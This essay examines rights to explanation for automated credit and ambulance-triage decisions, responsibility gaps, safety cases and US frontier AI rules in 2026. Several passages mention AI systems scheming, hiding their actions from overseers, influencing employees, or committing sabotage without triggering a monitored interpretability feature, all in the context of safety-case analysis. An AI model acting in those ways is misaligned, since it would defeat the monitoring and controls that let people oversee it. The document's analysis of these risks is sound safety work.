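The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued two documents on this problem. In one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. The Bureau also warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check that the approximations are accurate. This requirement would be a problem for a lender using a tool like LIME.

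The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) stated that lenders could not simply choose the closest reason from the checklist of common reasons in the Bureau's sample forms. For example, if an algorithm refused someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an accurate reason.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). But Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a law firm's list last updated in April 2026, still showed both as withdrawn.

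The duty still applies under Regulation B, which carries the weight of law and contains no exception for models that lenders find hard to understand. The circulars were the Bureau's interpretation of the law, and such guidance is not binding, as America's Credit Unions points out in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. In practice, though, lenders probably have less to fear. Morgan Lewis reports that the Bureau has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025.

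### What people need an explanation for

In an influential 2022 account, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued that explanations matter to the people who receive them because people have an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions about them. For this, people need to know something about the rules before a decision, so they can plan, and after it, so they can spot mistakes and hold someone responsible.

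CK might have wanted both. If she had known that moving house would lower her score, she could have signed the phone contract before moving. After the operator refused her, she needed to know what information the agency had used, in case it had her address wrong.

Vredenburgh thinks people need to know both how an institution actually makes its decisions and which rules should govern them. Suppose CK learns that her address lowered her score. If the agency's policy is to ignore addresses, she has found an error and can ask for a correction. If the policy is to count them, the system worked as intended, and she would have to argue that the policy is unfair. The causal explanation is the same in both cases, so she also needs to know the policy to decide which complaint to make.

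European and American law meet the first need better than the second. Sometimes another law supplies the missing standard, such as a ban on discrimination by sex or ethnicity. Where no such law applies, people have to guess what the company was trying to do unless it chooses to publish its policy.

Karlan and Kugelberg doubt that there is any general moral right to an explanation. They could accept Vredenburgh's description of these interests and still think that they are seldom at stake. They may be right, but this is a weak objection to a legal right, because people usually cannot tell whether a refusal rests on a mistake until someone explains it. A law that gave explanations only to people with a good complaint would require them to know that their complaint was good before they received the explanation.

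### A circuit-level description under each rule

Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had calculated CK's score with a neural network, and interpretability researchers had traced how the network produced it. They found a group of features that responds to districts where many people default, and another that strengthens the first group's effect for young applicants. When they switched off the first group, her score rose above the limit. They wrote this up in a 40-page report with diagrams.

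| Rule | Would the law require the report? | Would it be sufficient? | Could it be useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | No | No, because it is not concise or intelligible | Hardly to CK, but an expert could use it to check the company's explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not | No, because it omits what people did with the score | It could help the deployer describe the system's role |
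| Regulation B | No | No, unless the lender states the principal reasons | It could help the lender identify them |

The report would be close to useless to CK as it stands. Two sentences would help her much more: "Your address lowered your score, and your age made the effect larger. You would have passed with an address in most other districts." The company could probably have written them after running the model a few hundred times with different addresses and ages.

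The researchers' work would be more useful if the company needed to know whether the network was using the address to infer CK's ethnicity, because running the network with other addresses would not reveal this. Article 22(4) of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions based on ethnic origin and other sensitive data, with narrow exceptions. The report could then show that the decision was unlawful, and no explanation given to CK would make it lawful.

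This works only if the finding is true of the model. Reasonable analyses of the same network can contradict each other, and a company that told CK about the wrong mechanism would break the law, however sophisticated its methods. A simple test from outside the model may be safer evidence than a detailed circuit that nobody has checked.

None of these rules requires a company to understand its model's internals. But in Europe a company must explain the procedure it actually applied, and in the United States a lender must give its actual reasons. A company with no reliable way to find these out, either by examining the model's internals or by testing its behavior, cannot lawfully use the model for such decisions. Interpretability might therefore allow a company to use a model that would otherwise be too opaque, even though the applicant never sees the model's features.

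### Justification before deployment

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale think the law should require much more, and earlier. They argue that rules that apply only after a decision leave injured people to discover and prove the harm, often with little chance of a remedy. They would require a licence for high-risk AI. Before using a system, its developer would have to show that it is accurate, that it does not discriminate, manipulate or treat people unfairly, and that its purposes and legal basis are legitimate. Without that proof, using the system would be unlawful.

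Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal differs from a right to explanation in who has to act and what they have to show. In her dispute over a €10 phone contract, CK had to complain to a regulator, wait while the agency fought the regulator's order in court, and then go to court herself. Under the proposal, the agency would have had to defend its use of addresses before it scored anyone, and to give normative reasons for using them.

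A circuit-level description could support part of such an application. It might help show that a model does not infer ethnicity, although showing that something is absent would take a great deal of evidence. It would help less in showing that the model is accurate, which requires records of who paid their bills, and it would not help show that the purpose is legitimate.

The AI Act already partly does this. Providers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements, including on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, before putting them on the market. But for most Annex III systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, and these duties do not apply until December 2027. Malgieri and Pasquale wanted a wider scope, stronger requirements and more openness about how developers justify their systems.

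Their proposal seems right for systems that make thousands of consequential decisions a day, because a flaw can harm many people before anyone wins a case. But the proposal depends on regulators who can judge the evidence, and a slow or timid regulator might keep out systems that are fairer than the people they would replace. A licence also could not replace individual explanations. A licensed model that is right 99% of the time would still make 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and CK would need to find out whether her decision was one of them.

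## Who answers for the decision to deploy

Suppose the credit agency had understood its model perfectly and told CK exactly how it worked. She might still have wanted to know who decided to score people this way, and what she could do if they had decided badly. Similar questions arise on a larger scale when a company releases a powerful model. Even a correct and complete account of the mechanism would leave at least six of them open:

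- Who chose the acceptable level of risk, and what gave them the right to choose it?
- Who bears the harm, and who gains?
- Who is liable when something goes wrong?
- How can an affected person contest the result?
- Who checks the developer's evidence?
- Does the person who approves the release understand what they are approving?

The answers depend on people and institutions, so researchers cannot find them in the network.

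### An ambulance service with a perfect explanation

Imagine an ambulance service that takes 400,000 emergency calls a year and wants a model to rank them by urgency. Researchers have traced the whole model and can work out how it will treat any call. The model would make fewer dangerous mistakes than the staff who rank calls now. But it treats short, simple answers as a sign that the problem is minor, so it does worse with callers who speak little English.

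| Callers | Calls a year | Dangerous mistakes by staff | Dangerous mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who speak little English | 40,000 | 5 (1 in 8,000) | 12 (about 1 in 3,300) |
| Everyone else | 360,000 | 25 (1 in 14,400) | 8 (1 in 45,000) |
| Total | 400,000 | 30 | 20 |

Researchers cannot tell from the network whether 17 fewer mistakes for most callers make up for seven more for the others. Even calling the model safe requires a judgement about this. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. Researchers can measure how likely and how severe a harm is, but someone has to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

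*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a standard for such judgements proposed by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Their standard is that society should reduce the total risk from a technology and also minimise the risk to each person. If the failure rate is as low as technologically feasible, the remaining accidents may be nobody's fault, as when a well-built bridge collapses. The ambulance model reduces the total risk but does not minimise the risk to each person.

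Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that "as low as technologically feasible" sounds like a question for engineers. Engineers may sincerely believe they did everything anyone could expect, while a well-informed public disagrees. Courts have faced this problem in medical negligence cases and have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions about what counts as reasonable care, partly because those opinions can reflect the profession's interests. A developer that sets its own limit on catastrophic risk has a similar conflict of interest, and most of the people it exposes to that risk have never dealt with the developer.

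A safety case can at least make these choices visible. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument. It is balanced because it covers privacy, equity and other ethical issues alongside safety, and acknowledges the trade-offs between them. It is integrated because it combines the social, ethical and technical sides of assurance, and grounded because it builds on established practice in safety-critical industries. The University of York, where the researchers work, also intends it for frontier AI models.

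A developer making a BIG argument for the ambulance model would have to do more than show that 20 is less than 30. They would also have to explain whether, and why, the service may impose the seven extra mistakes on people who already find it harder to get help. Such an argument is clearly better than a safety case that reports only the total. But the developer could write a balanced argument and still decide alone to deploy the model, so someone else must review the argument and have the power to reject it.

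### When nobody seems to be to blame

Suppose the service adopts the model, and a caller dies after the model ranks the call too low. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) raises the worry that there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible for such a death. A person is responsible only if they had control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

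The manufacturer of an ordinary product hands control to the user by providing instructions on how the product will behave. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias thinks machines that learn in use break this arrangement. In one example, a lift in an office tower keeps adjusting itself to the building's traffic, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses an important meeting, and the company loses a lot of money as a result. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

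Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that there are at least four gaps, which have different causes:

- Culpability means deserving blame. A crash involving a self-driving car may have resulted from small contributions by the driver, the manufacturer, a software company and a regulator, each of whom has a decent excuse.
- Moral accountability means being able to explain one's actions to other people. A doctor who relies on an opaque model may be unable to tell a patient what the diagnosis is based on.
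- Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. When a welfare agency buys software, many of its choices pass to programmers at a private contractor, whom the public cannot question.
- Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm before it happens. The manager of a technology company may sincerely believe that protecting users' privacy is somebody else's job.

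A full account of the mechanism would help a good deal in the doctor's case, but very little in the contractor's or the manager's. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore deny that explainability is enough to close the gaps. Even a system that experts can explain after an accident may have been too complex for anyone to predict beforehand.

They also deny that it is necessary. A military commander who uses a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable can be to blame for the civilians it kills, because of that knowledge. The same goes for a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour. This seems right, and it weakens Matthias's argument considerably. AI developers often say that nobody fully understands their models, so they can hardly use their ignorance as an excuse for releasing one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it more controversial to blame the technology's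 developers, because developers have less power over such decisions.

Liability law can compensate people without settling who was to blame. Under a no-fault scheme, for example, the dead caller's family would receive money without having to prove negligence. But a rich company may treat the payments as a business expense, and liability generally does nothing about risky behaviour until someone can prove harm.

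Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to prevent the gaps by designing the whole system, including its staff and rules, for what they call meaningful human control. One condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people involved. The other, tracing, is that for each relevant action at least one person knows the system's abilities and limits well enough and understands that they may have to answer for what it does. At the ambulance service, that person could be a medical director who has seen the table and has the power to switch the model off, since someone appointed without that knowledge or power would only be a scapegoat.

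### What a developer could have foreseen

Interpretability researchers have a good reply to part of Matthias's argument, which relies on neural networks being black boxes. Matthias wrote that it was impossible to see what information a network stored or, more importantly, what information was missing. These researchers are trying to make this possible. If they succeed, developers will regain some of the knowledge that responsibility requires.

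In the ambulance case, the researchers discovered before the launch that the model treats short answers as reassuring, so the director cannot call the resulting deaths unforeseeable. If they had discovered this only after a death, the finding would have explained the mistake without showing that anyone was to blame. Blame would then depend on whether a reasonable check would have revealed the problem in time. Better tools raise this standard, because skipping a check is much harder to excuse when it takes an afternoon than when nobody knows how to do it.

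Mechanistic evidence could also help divide responsibility between organisations. Suppose the service had instructed the model to give less weight to calls with few details. Researchers might be able to show whether the deadly ranking resulted from that instruction or from something the model learned in the developer's training. This would matter a great deal in a dispute between the service and the developer, but it would not show which of them had promised to test the model on callers who speak little English.

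Companies may prefer not to look for flaws if finding one makes them easier to blame. Courts and regulators can discourage this by judging companies on what they should have known, not just on what they knew. If a model keeps learning in use, as Matthias's lift does, the developer will also have to keep examining it.

### The right to decide

The ambulance service might anticipate every death and compensate every family, and still lack the right to choose who faces the extra risk. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, treats this as a problem of power, meaning the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same to you. Lazar thinks power over others is justified only when people use it for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it.

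Using power properly requires public rules that those in power apply consistently, limits on what they may do, and ways for people to challenge them. Lazar assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, so someone can use power wisely without having the authority to use it.

Lazar adds that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them meet these standards. Suppose a town uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. The town did appoint this person, but nobody can verify it, so Lazar thinks the attempt to give the constable authority has failed.

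On this view, organisations that govern people through AI owe explanations mainly to the political community. This duty is different from an individual's right to an explanation of one decision, though Lazar regards the two as complementary. Explaining how a whole system makes decisions will often be enough, as long as citizens can use the explanation to judge whether the system is legitimate.

In the ambulance case, a bereaved family might learn why the model ranked one call low, but that call alone would not reveal that the model more than doubles the risk for people who speak little English. Individual complaints are therefore a poor way to find and correct the problem. Someone has to compare thousands of calls to see the pattern, and then be able to force a change.

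According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar wants the explanations to give the system's rules and show that its training data were appropriate, that it is robust, and that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons. Mechanistic evidence could support several of these claims. But Lazar identifies secrecy, complexity and inscrutability as separate causes of opacity, and interpretability does nothing about secrecy. OpenAI would not disclose GPT-4's training data or parameter count, and a developer could just as easily keep a complete account of its model secret.

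Governments can be secretive too. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and that only a select group of companies would know the details. The government has good reason to keep some test questions private, since developers could otherwise train models to pass them. It has much less reason to hide what level of risk it will accept, and citizens cannot judge whether the vetting is adequate without knowing that level.

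Lazar's strictest requirements apply to power that governs people, which means settling, implementing or enforcing an institution's rules. The ambulance model plausibly does this, but a coding assistant that helps someone write a game does not. Releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe is a harder case, because the developer exposes the public to a serious risk that they did not agree to and cannot easily escape, but does not govern them in the usual sense. Lazar thinks power needs stronger justification when the stakes are higher, so it would be odd to exempt the developer.

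### Whether the person who signs understands

The person who approves the release may know very little of what the researchers know. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety cases no longer show that anyone understands the system. In the past, people could hardly write a good safety case without understanding the system. Now they are under pressure to work quickly, and AI can produce documents that look coherent even if no one has understood them.

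The same could happen to mechanistic explanations. If AI agents traced every circuit in a model and wrote a complete, flawless 10,000-page account, the executive who signed the release might understand the model no better than before.

Barrett and colleagues think a decision-maker has to understand four things:

- The safety justification, which is essentially the safety case.
- The system in its context, including the people, controls and other software around the model.
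- The decision, including what it is for and what will happen if it is wrong.
- The choice of frame, which is why they are making this decision rather than a different one.

Even a complete mechanistic account would cover only part of the system and provide only some of the evidence needed to justify deploying it. It is also easy to neglect how the decision is framed, and a mistake in the framing can undermine the rest of the justification. The ambulance director might study the table carefully and still consider only whether the model or the staff should rank the calls, overlooking the option of dividing the calls between them. If staff ranked the calls from people who speak little English and the model ranked the rest, there would be only 13 dangerous mistakes a year.

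Barrett and colleagues propose two documents. One, the Understanding Basis, sets out the argument that the organisation understands enough to make the decision. It starts from a safety case and adds several checks, based partly on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin. The argument must be internally coherent, survive attempts to defeat it, and be "tethered" to evidence. It must also fit with knowledge in other fields, or explain why it doesn't.

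Elgin's most distinctive contribution is the felicitous falsehood, a simplification that is not literally true but is true enough to help people understand. Safety cases are full of simplifications, and the method requires their writers to find and justify each one. For example, a developer might assume that an AI hides its actions much as a human would. That assumption could be useful or disastrous, depending on whether the AI has ways of hiding that no human has. The writers also have to check whether the case looks coherent only because it leaves out awkward facts.

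The Personal Understanding Statement is about the individual who decides. For each of the four things, this person has to show that they can do five:

- reason from the evidence to the main claims
- explain the case in their own words
- predict what would follow if something changed
- challenge the case by finding weaknesses
- revise it, by working out how it would have to change to support the decision

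An assessor might test these abilities by asking the decision-maker to defend the case without AI help, or to find the flaw in a plausible argument an AI wrote.

No one person can understand every part of a large system, so the statement allows what Barrett and colleagues call warranted deference. The decision-maker can rely on an expert's understanding, but must say where they do so and why the expert deserves that trust. They also keep a register of what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. If only the result of an evaluation matters, they can sign without knowing how the evaluation works. If the decision depends on something they don't understand, they have to learn it, justify relying on someone else, or refuse to decide.

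An executive who releases a model because a feature associated with harmful plans stayed inactive does not need to know how to train a sparse autoencoder, but they should be able to explain what would follow if the model could commit sabotage without activating that feature.

### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. A team of four spent 12 weeks playing the experts who build the case and the person who decides. They had to show that the risk of physical harm was very low and that losses from bad code would stay below $10 million.

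They began with a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that its models cannot scheme well enough to cause severe harm. RobotCorp could not rely on it because it covered only use inside Google and depended on oversight that a customer does not get with the model. Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. Barrett and colleagues sensibly recommend that AI developers give customers safety cases for the model as a component, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries.

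The team then limited the agent to the product development team and added monitoring and ways to stop harmful code. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence, so that RobotCorp might be able to justify deployment later. The team compared its case with official advice on human insiders who turn against their employers, and found that it had overlooked the possibility that the agent might influence employees or give a malicious person access to company systems.

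The team listed 18 defeaters and had not fully resolved 17 of them. Barrett and colleagues point out that an open defeater shows where more work is needed and does not mean that the case will fail. One defeater bears directly on who chooses the acceptable risk, because nobody had explained where the main safety claim's target of 1 in 10,000 came from. The method was good at exposing that the target lacked a justification, but it could not provide one.

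The most important part of the method remains untested. The team designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but never gave them to anyone, so it is unclear whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from a well-rehearsed presentation. The new controls did not exist, so the team could not check the evidence for them. The team also did not estimate its overall confidence or compare the cost of the controls with the benefits of faster programming.

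Barrett and colleagues report that their checks improved the design, which is encouraging. But the method's advantage is hard to judge, because its developer supported the trial and no other team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case. The best evidence for the personal statement is that writing one made team members admit that they did not fully understand a case they had built themselves.

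This will be harder for large companies, where a chief executive may defer to the head of technology, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify such a chain of deference. Even an executive who passed every test would have shown that they understood the risk, but not that they were entitled to impose it on the public.

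### What the rules require in December 2026

Most outside checks on developers' evidence still depend on the developers' cooperation. METR, for example, could review Anthropic's risk report only because the company gave it access. The American government has testing agreements with developers, which it extended in May to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Several American states have begun to make some duties compulsory for developers.

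California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A fine that small raises Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry about companies that can easily afford to pay.

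Illinois has gone further in checking the evidence by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law as the first in any state to require such audits.

Federal commitments are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, and says the terms tell companies to press ahead and police themselves.

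The accord originally had no deadlines, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. There is no deadline for the auditors' work itself. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the technical controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

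These rules address some of the six questions much better than others:

| Question | What the rules contribute | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the acceptable risk? | Published frameworks can reveal the developer's choice | Whether the public accepts it |
| Who bears the harm, and who gains? | Incident reports may reveal some of the harm | Whether the distribution is fair |
| Who is liable? | Fines for breaking the state rules | Who compensates victims |
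| How can people contest the result? | Very little, though other laws give some people a right to an explanation | How a group can challenge a pattern of harm |
| Who checks the evidence? | Auditors, by law in Illinois from 2028 and voluntarily under the accord | How much access auditors get, and what they test |
| Does the person who signs understand? | Board reviews under the accord | Whether anyone tests their understanding |

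Interpretability could make the audits more useful, because an auditor with access to the model could repeat the developer's experiments. But the auditor also needs a standard to judge the results against. If the developer sets that standard, the audit can at best confirm that the developer met it.
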